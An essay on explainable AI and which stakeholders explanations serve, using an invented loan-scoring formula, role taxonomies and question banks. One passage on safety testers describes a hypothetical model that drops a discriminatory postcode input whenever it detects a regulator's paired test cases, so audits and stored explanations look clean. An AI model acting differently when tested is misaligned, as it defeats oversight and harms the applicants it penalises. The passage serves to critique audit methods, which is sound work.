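# Who Interpretability Is For: Users, Affected People, Regulators and Developers

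## What it means to explain a model, and who asks

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It has been prominent since about 2016, as models that learn their rules from data moved into lending, medicine and the courts. Researchers in the field also use the term interpretability, but they have not fully agreed on what it means. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers used it for several distinct ideas and often did not define it. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, defined it as how far someone can understand and use what a system reveals about its workings. Under that definition, anyone who calls a model interpretable has to say for whom. ISO's technical specification on the subject (2025) also ties its methods to the objectives of stakeholders, including academia, industry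 and policy makers.

The psychologist Denis Hilton wrote in 1990 that the verb "explain" takes three terms: "Someone explains something to someone". Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) begin their argument in *Explainable AI* with this line. The last "someone" is the recipient, who may be a person, an organization or a machine. Hilton also divided explaining into two stages, as Miller (2017) recounts in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. The explainer first works out why something happened, then conveys it to somebody. An explainer can complete the first stage perfectly and still fail at the second.

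A medical example in Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) shows how that can happen. Paresis is a late complication of syphilis, and in the example it has no other cause. A doctor who knows this, and knows that a patient has paresis, learns nothing from hearing that the patient had syphilis, because she has already inferred it. Someone who doesn't know the link needs to be told both that the patient had syphilis and that syphilis causes paresis. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) builds on this idea and represents the listener's uncertainty as a probability distribution over the causal situations she thinks possible. A good speaker chooses a message by working out how that listener will interpret it.

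Listeners also differ in what they compare the event with. Miller and colleagues report that most philosophers and psychologists who study explanation take "Why P?" to be short for "Why P rather than Q?", with Q usually left unspoken. If Mr. Jones opened the window because he was hot, that explanation satisfies someone who expected the window to stay shut. It doesn't help someone wondering why he didn't turn on the air conditioner instead, because being hot would explain either action.

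### A declined loan

Take an invented lender that computes a score for every applicant:

s = 0.05 × income in thousands − 0.8 × missed payments − 0.6 × postcode flag

The flag is 1 for people who live in certain postcodes and 0 for everyone else. The lender approves applicants who score 1.0 or more. One applicant earns 40 thousand, has missed one payment and lives in a flagged postcode. Her score is 2.0 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.6, so the lender declines her.

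Any one of three changes would have reversed the decision. With the missed payment cleared, she scores 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4. With an income of 48, she scores 2.4 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.0, which is just enough. With an address outside the flagged postcodes, she scores 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2.

Solving the formula for income gives the lender's whole policy in a small table.

| Missed payments | Income needed, no flag (thousands) | Income needed, with flag (thousands) |
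|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 36 | 48 |
| 2 | 52 | 64 |

In every row, an applicant with the postcode flag needs 12 thousand more in income to get the same decision. For people with one missed payment who earn at least 36 thousand but less than 48 thousand, the decision depends only on their postcode.

Real credit models can have roughly this form. Lipton notes that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and that it cites interpretability as a reason.

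### Ways of explaining the decision

The lender could publish the formula. That would be transparency, which Lipton describes as answering how the model works. In the strictest form of transparency, a person can work through the whole calculation from the inputs and weights in reasonable time, as anyone can with this formula. This quickly gets harder as a model grows. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network, so this formula is easy to follow because it is short as well as linear.

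When the model is too large to read, or the lender wants to keep it secret, the explanation has to be post-hoc, meaning that it is produced after the output and not read directly off the model's workings. One kind points to similar past cases, and another is a paragraph of generated text. Lipton observes that people mostly explain their own decisions this way too, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

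Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers a model's overall decision logic, as the income table does, while a local explanation covers one decision. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the local example "Why did my loan get rejected?" and notes that answers to such questions do not add up to an understanding of the system. Local answers can also take less computation. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that even for linear models, it is harder to find the smallest set of inputs that fixes the output for the whole model than for a single case.

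Much of the writing on explaining loan decisions concerns the counterfactual explanation, which states how the inputs would have had to differ for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as an explanation companies could give without disclosing any internal logic. They wanted it to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. Ideally, the explanation describes the smallest change that would alter the output, so somebody must decide whether a difference of 8,000 in income is smaller than a difference of one missed payment. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies across the data, which they call only a sensible first choice.

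Three counterfactuals are true for the declined applicant, and the lender chooses which to send her. A considerate lender would probably send "clear the missed payment", because she can do that but cannot easily change her postcode. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a drawback of this choice. An applicant may get useful advice but never learn what else counted against her in the model, and the company that turned her down decides what she learns.

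Feature attribution looks more complete because it assigns every input a share of the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method. For a linear model with independent inputs, each share is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between this applicant's value and the average. Suppose the average applicant earns 50 thousand and has 0.5 missed payments, and a quarter of applicants carry the flag. The average score is then 1.95, and the shares must add up to the drop from 1.95 to this applicant's 0.6. One could equally well measure the shares from zero instead of from the average.

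| Input | Share, measured from zero | Share, measured from the average applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 40 thousand | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| One missed payment | −0.80 | −0.40 |
| Postcode flag | −0.60 | −0.45 |
| Sum | 0.60 | −1.35 |

Her income is the only thing in her favour when measured from zero but the biggest mark against her when measured from the average, and neither column contains an error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that no attribution method avoids such choices and that a list of shares means little without its reference point. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The choice also affects the postcode flag. If nine in ten applicants carried it, its share measured from the average would shrink to −0.06, even with the same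 rule and the same woman.

All of these accounts are faithful to the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. If the lender wrote that the applicant had not been in her job long enough, she might well believe it, but the score doesn't use length of employment. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and they give the example of a judge who trusts such an explanation when using a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend.

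Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that nobody can check faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. If a model only adds up three terms, a sceptic can check the explanation by redoing the sum. For large models, researchers rely on indirect tests, whose results can vary across tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect explanations ever to be perfectly faithful and would rather measure faithfulness by degree.

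### What each party wants to know

Tomsett and colleagues, who distinguish six roles around a system, use a loan application as one of their scenarios. Four people are enough here.

The applicant is the affected person, someone others make a decision about with a system's help. She knows her own record but not the rule. She mostly wants the loan, so "clear the missed payment" is useful advice because it is true, she can probably do it, and it would bring her score to 1.4. If she suspects unfair treatment, she needs more than this advice, which would not itself lead her to suspect it.

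The loan officer is a user, someone who acts on the system's output. He may know the rule but be unsure of the facts of this case. The applicant fell short by 0.4, and a single missed payment lowers the score by 0.8, so if that entry in her file is a clerical mistake, the decision is wrong. With a list of the inputs and their weights, he can see which entries to check.

A regulator's question concerns many applicants at once. She wants to know why the lender declined this woman but not a neighbour across the postcode boundary with the same income and the same missed payment. The missed payment cannot explain the difference, because both of them have one.

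Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that a counterfactual that leaves an attribute unchanged is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, on data known to produce bias against Black students. The counterfactuals for Black students included a change of race and those for white students did not, so a white student could not have learned from his own explanation that race affected the model's predictions. To assess systematic bias, they recommend large-scale statistics over explanations of individual decisions. The regulator may not need to see inside the model, because it could submit two made-up applications that differ only in postcode and would get back scores of 1.2 and 0.6.

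The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office has handled a case similar to the postcode flag. In a 2025 settlement document, it alleged that the student lender Earnest had used a variable called the Cohort Default Rate in its underwriting, with disparate outcomes for applicants, and had sent inaccurate and non-specific denial notices. The variable is the average loan default rate associated with a particular school, so it describes a group rather than the individual borrower. The Attorney General, quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG Reaches Settlement With Student Loan Company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025), said it was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. Earnest denied every allegation, as ConsumerAffairs reported in *Earnest Operations reaches settlement with Massachusetts attorney general*, but agreed to pay $2.5 million and stop using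 the variable.

The engineer, a developer who builds or maintains the system, wants to know what rule it follows. Advice to individual applicants is very weak evidence of that rule. A second lender with no postcode flag and a stricter cut-off of 1.6 would score the same applicant at 1.2 and decline her. Clearing the missed payment would take her to 2.0, and an income of 48 would take her to exactly 1.6. Both lenders would give the applicant the same two pieces of advice, and the advice would be exactly correct, even though only one lender penalises postcodes. The engineer has to vary the postcode or read the formula to tell the two rules apart. This is harder when training produced the rule, and harder still if training gave the system an objective that nobody wrote down.

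Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, describe such differences with two terms from software engineering. Verification checks that people have built a system right, and validation checks that they have built the right system. They suggest that developers care more about verification and users and critics more about validation, but admit that this risks overgeneralising. The loan example supports their caution. If the lender's managers asked for the flag, the code passes verification and the objection to it is only about validation, but if nobody asked for it, the engineer has a bug to find.

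### The precedent in expert systems

Builders of expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules in fields such as medicine, had already separated these purposes in the 1970s and 1980s. Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command to help debug MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on treating infections. The command displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan's 1984 book on MYCIN, recounts how the MYCIN group built a translator after realising that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician.

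In *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) listed four functions of explanation. The first was to help developers find errors while building the system. The other three were to reassure users, persuade them of unexpected advice, and teach them. Their prototype also adjusted its answers to the user's expertise. When a user with a self-rated expertise of 3 out of 10 asked how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones, the program gave a two-step chain through high blood calcium. It included the cell biology only for users who rated themselves higher. Preece and colleagues recall that older rule traces were often hard for developers to interpret and largely unintelligible to end-users.

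Researchers still disagree about whom XAI has served and whom it should serve. Miller and colleagues argued in 2017 that most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves and neglecting the intended users. Others argue nearly the opposite, that the field has written mainly for lay people and institutions, while safety depends on a developer or auditor who can verify what a system is optimizing.

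## Taxonomies of the people who receive explanations

Since 2018, researchers have proposed many ways to classify the people who receive explanations of AI systems. Most sort people by their role in relation to a system or by how much they know about AI, though some start from the questions people ask. The choice matters because designers tend to infer what people need from the category they fall into. If a bank classes both its loan officers and its customers as "users", it will probably write one explanation for both.

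### Six roles around a system

Tomsett and colleagues define six roles for those who interact with a machine learning system or are affected by it. Creators build or own the system. Operators enter its inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions informed by those outputs. Decision-subjects are people affected by the decisions, and data-subjects are people whose personal data was used to train the system. Examiners test, audit or investigate it. One person can hold several roles, and a machine could hold some of them.

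For each role, they ask what its holder wants and what would help. This can be explanations of particular outputs or transparency, by which they mean information about the system's internals and training data. In one of their scenarios, a judge consults a system that predicts how dangerous a defendant would be on release, then decides whether to grant bail and at what amount.

| Role | In the bail scenario | Goal | Explanations of outputs | Transparency |
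|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | The legal software company and its staff | Improve the system's accuracy, efficiency, fairness or safety | Yes | Yes |
| Operator | The judge or other court staff | Enter the right data and pass on useful information | Yes | If they need it to query the system well |
| Executor | The judge | Make a good decision | Yes | Unlikely to matter much, unless also the operator |
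| Decision-subject | The defendant | Learn why, and perhaps challenge or change the decision | Yes | Sometimes |
| Data-subject | Previous defendants | Protect their privacy and know how their data affects others | No, unless also an operator | Yes |
| Examiner | The defendant's lawyers, on appeal | Test, audit or investigate | Yes | Yes |

The previous defendants are easy to forget, and they may not know that anyone trained a system on their records. One of them might object to a court judging strangers by his past and ask the company to delete his data. Deleting it would immediately change a nearest-neighbour model, which compares each new case with stored ones, but a neural network would keep what it learned until someone retrained it. He wouldn't learn which kind of model the court uses from an explanation of one bail decision.

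The lawyers have more demanding needs because they are examining a past decision. Tomsett and colleagues want the system to store its original explanation or be able to regenerate an identical one. The lawyers may also want to try new cases, for instance to see how sensitive the prediction was to one entry in the file, and the system would have to respond as it would have on the day of the decision. That could require a lot of resources if the system keeps learning.

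The table implies that the judge's need for transparency depends on who runs the software, which is odd because she is equally responsible for the decision either way. If she runs it herself, she is an operator as well as an executor, and she may need to know something about its internals to ask it good questions. If a clerk runs it and hands her the result, she is only an executor, and transparency supposedly matters little to her.

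In the medical scenario, the researchers debated whether the executor was the doctor or the patient, and eventually listed both. The doctor enters the patient's data, the system suggests a likely diagnosis or possible treatments, and the doctor discusses these with the patient. The doctor seems to be the executor because they act on the system's advice and a professional body would hold them responsible. But the patient ultimately decides whether to have the treatment, or a parent or guardian does if the patient is a child.

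Whether a patient counts only as a decision-subject or also as an executor changes what she needs from an explanation. As a decision-subject, she needs to know why the doctor chose a treatment. As an executor, she needs enough information to choose for herself. Tomsett and colleagues point out that the best option for a terminally ill patient depends on how she weighs a longer life against a more comfortable one. Explaining the reasons for the system's top recommendation might therefore satisfy her as a decision-subject but be of little use to her as an executor.

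In the loan scenario, people's roles depend on who sets the rules. Senior employees are executors because they have already fixed the business logic, which makes customer-facing staff operators. By that test, the hypothetical lender's loan officer doesn't really make the decision, even if he tells the applicant about it.

### Four communities with different motives

The same five researchers (Preece and colleagues) soon published a second list, which groups people by community and motive: developers, theorists, ethicists and users. Developers want to test and debug the applications they build. Theorists want to understand how AI works, especially deep neural networks. The first list had placed both groups among the creators. Ethicists want assurance that systems are fair and accountable. They include lawyers, journalists and politicians as well as many computer scientists, so they appear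 in all six of the earlier roles. Users need help deciding whether to act on an output, or justifying what they did.

Developers and theorists are concerned with verification (building the system right), while users and ethicists are concerned with validation (building the right system). According to Preece and colleagues, verification requires looking inside the system, because it matters how the system works. Post-hoc explanations are often useful for validation, where what the system does matters more.

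They also borrow a scheme of knowns and unknowns, defined from the system's point of view. Known knowns are the training and test data, which developers concentrate on. Known unknowns are the new cases the system is meant to handle, and users value it for handling them. Unknown knowns are outside the system's scope but known to people elsewhere, and they include some biases. In the loan example, residents might remember that lenders used to avoid the flagged postcodes, although the lender's data contains no record of it. Preece and colleagues consider validation the key to finding unknown knowns. Unknown unknowns concern all four communities.

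The fourth community, users, is the weak point of this list. Preece and colleagues give the example of an insurer that uses an AI tool to decide whether to sell someone a policy and at what price. They count the staff who operate the tool, the company's director and the clients all as users, even though the director and the clients have opposite interests in the price. They concede in a footnote that decision-subjects might belong with the ethicists instead, depending on how much power they feel they have over the effects of the outputs, so a declined applicant who decides to appeal could move from one community to the other.

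The paper ends with a proposal for layered explanations that each community could unpack to the depth it needs. According to the paper, the first three communities write most of the literature on explanation, and users generally do not contribute to it.

### Sorting by expertise, or by job

Other researchers sort people by what they know. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes several such schemes, including one that divides people into AI novices, data experts and AI experts. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) argues that most users fall into one of three types according to their expertise in data analysis, and that this directly influences the explanations they need. Domain experts, one of the three types, know their own field well but little or nothing about machine learning.

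Expertise clearly affects what a person can follow, but *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in 2022, found that few studies had tested explanations of complex models on non-experts. Most studies with human participants used simple models. "Novice" is also a very broad category, which could include the defendant in the bail scenario, the patient in the medical one and quite possibly the judge.

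In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) identified three roles from interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies. Model builders design models, test them and connect them to the company's data. Model breakers check that a model behaves as it should, and they may be domain experts, product managers or auditors concerned with legal compliance. Model consumers, such as doctors and bank representatives, use the results. One person can hold more than one role.

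The interviews are most informative about how these people work together. Breakers often get involved before a model exists. In heavily regulated industries, builders and auditors sometimes write a "model white paper" together, explaining each input and why using it does not risk breaking the law. At the invented lender, somebody would have had to defend the postcode flag at this stage. Participants also said they struggled to work out what colleagues in other roles didn't know, and that they explained models partly to win trust within the company.

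Seventeen of the 22 participants described themselves as data scientists or machine learning engineers, so the three roles largely reflect how builders see everyone else. Many also said that a model's end-users were often employees of the same company. A loan applicant fits none of the three roles well, because she neither builds nor checks the model, and the bank representative consumes its output.

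### Separating what people know from what they need

Suresh and colleagues object to both kinds of scheme. They argue that sorting people by role implicitly ties what a person needs to what she knows. Researchers assume that creators need detailed debugging tools because creators know the most about machine learning, but an auditor who knows much less might want the same detail. They also consider roles too coarse. Doctors and patients could both count as consumers in Hong and colleagues' scheme, and calling them both executors is no more precise, because the doctor decides what to recommend and the patient decides whether to accept it. A person's needs can also change as she gets used to a system, even if her role stays the same.

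Expertise doesn't lie on a single line from novice to expert. Suresh and colleagues cite a study of medical practitioners who wanted a primer on AI but could already reason about it from their experience with other clinical technologies. They understood that its output would be imperfect and could list cases on which to test it.

Their alternative describes knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge comes in three kinds. Formal knowledge is codified theory, such as that found in textbooks. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply theory, usually with tools, and is learned through practice. Personal knowledge comes from a person's own experience and includes the values of their culture. Each kind can occur in three contexts: machine learning, the data domain (the subject of the data, such as medicine or credit), and the milieu (the physical and social surroundings in which people encounter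 the system).

The researchers tested this vocabulary on 58 papers about interpretability and its users. At least two of them coded each paper and discussed disagreements until they resolved them. A paper could fall into several cells of the grid. The numbers below are the counts of papers in each cell.

| Context | Formal knowledge | Instrumental knowledge | Personal knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
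| Machine learning | The mathematics of models and training: 15 | Familiarity with toolkits and ready-made models: 23 | Tricks of the trade: 2 |
| Data domain | Theories of disease, or case law: 19 | Practical skill, such as a clinician's: 17 | Memories of similar events: 12 |
| Milieu | Theories of redlining or mass incarceration: 4 | Familiarity with everyday AI, such as virtual assistants: 10 | Lived experience and attitudes: 13 |

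Suresh and colleagues divide needs into three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding a model and trusting it, which they regard as too broad for anyone to achieve directly. The next level has seven objectives.

| Objective | Papers out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Debug or improve a model | 21 |
| Justify or explain actions that the output influenced | 21 |
| Ensure compliance with standards or regulations | 17 |
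| Work out how to act on the output | 13 |
| Learn about the subject the model deals with | 10 |
| Contest a decision | 7 |
| Understand how one's data is used | 6 |

The lowest level consists of five tasks: judging whether a prediction is reliable, detecting mistaken or discriminatory behaviour, finding out what information the model uses, finding out how each factor affects the output, and learning the model's strengths and limits. A task can serve several objectives. For example, detecting discrimination could help an applicant contest a refusal, a loan officer decide how much weight to give a score, and an engineer fix the model.

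At the invented lender, the engineer has formal and instrumental knowledge of machine learning but may know nothing about the postcodes. The applicant cannot read the formula but may know who lives on each side of the boundary and how banks have treated them. If the lender assigns needs by role, the engineer gets debugging tools and the applicant gets advice about her missed payment. She then has no way to find the flag, though she is the person best able to recognise it as a fault. Suresh and colleagues would count debugging among her possible objectives too, and they draw on research traditions which hold that people who live with an error often notice it sooner than those who made it.

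Suresh and colleagues give a lending example that concerns redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to whole neighbourhoods, historically on racial lines. An applicant from such a neighbourhood wants to contest a refusal, and the lender tells her that she would have got the loan with $3,000 more in income. They argue that this explanation puts the burden on her to change and helps to preserve the existing hierarchy. They would rather warn her that the system may be discriminating, which would give her better grounds for a challenge.

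The counts suggest that researchers had paid much less attention to contesting decisions and to the use of personal data than to debugging. The papers that discussed these two objectives mostly made the legal case for them and did not build methods to meet them. However, the sample is biased toward papers that had given some thought to recipients, because Suresh and colleagues left out papers that introduced a technique without discussing its target users.

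The grid can help researchers design experiments. A researcher who can't recruit enough doctors might use medical students instead, if the study depends on the formal knowledge both groups share. A study of loan explanations is harder to run with substitutes, because people without an applicant's experiences may react differently.

This much detail leaves designers with many combinations to consider. Nine kinds of knowledge and seven objectives give 63 pairs before anyone chooses a task, and a real person has several kinds of knowledge at once. Suresh and colleagues showed that their terms can describe existing papers, but they call the claim that the terms would improve studies speculative. Later writers still classify people by role. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) uses four roles (developers, operators, validators and subjects) and gives each a fixed level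 of knowledge. It rates subjects, such as patients and customers, as low in both domain and technical knowledge. The low rating for domain knowledge seems wrong for many patients who have managed a chronic illness for twenty years.

### Starting from the questions

A designer can also skip categorizing people and find out what they ask. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, listed the questions that existing XAI methods could answer, added questions about a model's data, performance and output, and then discussed the list with 20 design practitioners at IBM who knew their products' users well. The resulting question bank has nine main categories. The declined loan applicant's case illustrates each one.

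| Question | Answer in the loan example |
|---|---|
| How does the model work overall? | The formula and the cut-off of 1.0 |
| Why this output? | Income added 2.0, the missed payment took away 0.8 and the postcode flag took away 0.6 |
| Why not a different output? | The score was 0.4 short |
| What if an input changed? | With an address outside the flagged postcodes, the score would be 1.2 |
| How could the output become the desired one? | Clear the missed payment, or earn 48 thousand |
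| What could change without altering the output? | Income, as long as it stays below 48 thousand |
| What data did the model learn from? | Not in the formula |
| How well does the model perform? | Not in the formula |
| What does the output mean, and what can people do with it? | Not in the formula, apart from the cut-off |

A lender that published its whole formula would still leave three of the nine questions largely unanswered. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, cite the last three categories as a reason to define explanation broadly, since people want to know about a model's data and performance as well as its internals.

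The practitioners supplied 170 questions that users had asked or might ask, and 124 of them fitted the categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the others as too specific to particular products and used the remaining 24 to extend the question bank. They also asked what makes people want one kind of answer over another. Besides the person's role, the practitioners mentioned their reason for asking, their knowledge and attitude, the kind of data, the stakes and urgency of the decision, and the stage of use. One practitioner worked on a supply-chain tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users needed to know the reason for a delay to decide what to do next. They could do nothing about the weather, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem.

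Liao and Varshney similarly argue that the same decision-maker can need different explanations at different times. A doctor who uses a system to assess patients' risk wants an overview of how it works when she first gets it. When she has a patient in front of her, she wants to know why the system gave that patient a particular score. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a procedure in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*. A team collects users' questions, chooses techniques that can answer them, and then judges the design by the same questions. They tried the procedure on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

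Interviews with a different group of professionals are also evidence against fixed categories. For *Explainable AI: Roles and Stakeholders, Desirements and Challenges*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people with experience of AI or autonomous systems, at least 16 of whom had worked in more than one role. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, report that these people took up the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles they did not hold. People in different roles often wanted the same explanation, and Hoffman and colleagues concluded that different groups need different explanations only to a limited extent. An earlier version of the study, *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems* (Hoffman, Klein and colleagues, 2021), calls the concept of a stakeholder misleading and warns against pigeonholing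 people.

The sample was small and unusual, with 18 mid-career or senior professionals who all had postgraduate degrees and spoke from their work in roles such as developer, evaluator and legal adviser. The listed roles did not include patient or loan applicant. These professionals can, unsurprisingly, imagine one another's jobs, but the finding may not extend to someone who encounters a system only when it contributes to a decision against her.

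A list of users' questions can miss some of their needs. Liao and colleagues learned about users from designers, and they deliberately built their first list around what current methods could answer, so a need that no method served was less likely to appear on it. People also ask only what occurs to them, so the declined applicant won't ask about the postcode flag if she has no reason to suspect it exists.

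### What roles still show

A list of questions also leaves out what each person means to do with the answer. Suppose the applicant's lawyer and an analyst at the lender have the same training and both ask how much the postcode flag affects the score. They would fall in the same cells of the grid and perform the same task, but their roles make it obvious that the lawyer wants to overturn the decision and the analyst may want to defend it.

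Tomsett and colleagues suggest that a system's owners can use the roles to identify people whose goals conflict and plan how to manage those conflicts. The lender in their loan scenario may fear that an applicant who understands the system will game it. On a website that sells advertising, visitors who learn how the targeting works may hide their data, which makes them less valuable to the site.

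The lender's fear of gaming is more justified for some inputs than for others. If the applicant learned about the postcode flag and gave a relative's address, she would be gaming the system, because the lender would approve her although she would be no more likely to repay. If she learned about the missed payment and cleared it, the lender might reasonably see a better borrower. Fear of gaming is therefore a reason to withhold some facts about some inputs, but a poor reason to withhold everything. The lender can also use it as a respectable excuse for not mentioning the postcode flag, the input the applicant has most reason to dispute.

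Conflicts can also arise inside the lender. The head of AI at a bank told Hong and colleagues that representatives have a strong interest in granting more loans and look for explanations that would help them turn a refusal into an approval. Another participant thought that sales staff were often more curious than the customer about why a loan had failed. Risk managers at the same lender would presumably prefer some of those refusals to stand.

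Suresh and colleagues recognize such conflicts. They discuss power at length and warn that designers who don't involve people with opposing interests will build for those already in charge. But their grid has no column for whose side a person is on. When they coded the 58 papers, they found explanations meant to persuade users, a purpose that researchers on medical expert systems had acknowledged in 1981. They left persuasion out of the framework because someone else, such as the company deploying the system, imposed that need on the recipient. That is reasonable for a list of recipients' needs, but it means the framework omits cases in which an explanation works against the person reading it.

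### Where safety testers fit

Safety testers are examiners in Tomsett's six-role taxonomy, as are auditors and forensic investigators. All three need both explanations and transparency. They differ mainly in timing, because testers ideally work before deployment and consider outputs the system might produce, while auditors and investigators examine outputs it has already produced.

The standards body IEEE divides this group more finely in P7001, its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. According to Winikoff and colleagues, the standard has five groups: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The last three would all be examiners in the older scheme. Safety certifiers should be able to find out how the developers verified and validated the system.

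These lists cover what an examiner wants to know. Tomsett and colleagues define an explanation as information a system provides about the cause of its output. They seem to assume that an examiner who gets more of this information will be better informed, and they do not ask whether the system might mislead her.

That need not be so. Suppose the lender's model ignores the postcode flag whenever two applications that are identical except for postcode arrive close together, as they would in a regulator's test. The regulator's two made-up applications now both score 1.2, while the real applicant still scores 0.6. The lender can give the regulator an accurate explanation of each test score that gives the postcode no weight, and it can store the explanations and reproduce them word for word on appeal. A programmer would have to write that rule deliberately, but a model that learns its own rules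 might learn a similar one without anyone intending it.

Winikoff and colleagues come closer to the problem with a scoresheet for assessing systems, which includes an entry on how faithful the explanations are and what the developers did to ensure this. They suggest running hypothetical cases to see whether changing the supposed reason changes the behaviour. This should catch many explanations that no longer match the model, but it would fail on the altered lender, because the model drops the flag when it is given hypothetical cases. Hoffman and colleagues also found that people need to know how a system "fails and misleads", but the examples in their interviews are mostly of errors on unusual cases or unsuitable data, which occur whether or not anyone is testing the system.

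An examiner who could read the altered formula would find the extra rule quickly. This is a problem for Preece and colleagues' pairing of validation with post-hoc methods, since here she can't tell whether it is the right system without looking at how it works. For a large neural network, the nearest thing to reading the formula is mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal representations and computations that produce a model's behaviour. Dhar and colleagues include two of its methods in their guide to which explanations suit whom. Circuit tracing follows how parts of a network work together to produce an output, and sparse autoencoders break its internal activity into features that a person may recognise. They write that auditors may need mechanistic as well as behavioural evidence, but their table of methods lists both techniques only for developers. An auditor who followed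 the table would have only methods for studying how outputs respond to inputs.

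## The case for explaining to the people who use a system's output

Users have the most practical claim to an explanation, because the good a decision aid does depends on how they use it. Suppose the invented lender lets its loan officer overrule the score. Over 100 applications, the score is right in 85, and the officer alone would be right in 75. Both are right in 65 cases, only the score in 20, only the officer in 10, and neither in 5. The lender gets 75 decisions right if the officer ignores the score, however good the model is, and 85 if he always follows it. It gets 95 if he can tell which of them is right whenever he and the score disagree, and an explanation is supposed to help him do that.

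Miller and colleagues argued that such an explanation has to suit the officer, not the engineer who built the model. They borrowed their subtitle from Alan Cooper's book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, which blamed poorly designed software on programmers who design for themselves. They thought XAI would probably fail in the same way if the experts who understand the models best also decided what counts as a good explanation. They wanted researchers to start from what psychologists and philosophers know about how people explain things to each other, and then test the results on people. They didn't demand a human experiment in every paper, but they supported the emphasis on human evaluation from sponsors such as the XAI programme at DARPA, the US military research agency.

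### How people explain things to each other

Miller and colleagues consider perhaps the most important finding to be that why-questions are contrastive. As in the example of Mr. Jones and his window, a good answer depends on what the listener is comparing the event with. It may be hard to build software that can identify the comparison a user has in mind. But once the comparison is identified, the explanation is easier to produce, because the software only has to find the difference between two cases and can ignore every cause they share.

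People also rarely give or expect a complete list of causes. They select one or two and let the listener fill in the rest. If a cigarette sets light to some boxes and a warehouse burns down, people mention the cigarette and leave out the oxygen, although the fire needed both. People generally prefer causes close to the event, but they will go further back to reach a human action or something abnormal. In this example, they would probably go past the burning boxes to whoever dropped the cigarette.

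Explanations also follow the rules of conversation. According to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, speakers should say only what they believe, say no more than necessary, stay relevant and be clear. Suppose the loan officer asks why an applicant's score has fallen from 1.4 to 0.6 since last month. "She missed a payment" is a good answer. Reciting the whole formula would be accurate but would include her income and postcode, which haven't changed. Liao and Varshney conclude from the social nature of explanation that XAI systems should be interactive, which would let a user ask for the rest.

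### Simple explanations and likely ones

This research also creates a difficulty for anyone building on it. Miller and colleagues report that people don't judge explanations mainly by how likely they are to be true and disproportionately prefer simple ones.

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, tested this preference with invented diseases. Students played a doctor whose alien patient had two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one each. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the most satisfying explanation. That is reasonable, since catching two diseases is usually less likely than catching one.

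In the next experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many of the 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. An alien was about ten times as likely to have both common diseases as to have the rare one, but more than a third of the students chose the rare one. Across all versions, the students behaved as if the simpler explanation had been about four times as likely before they learned the numbers. Most could do the arithmetic, since 69% solved a separate problem that required it. Students could overcome the preference when the information left no doubt that the two-disease explanation was more likely.

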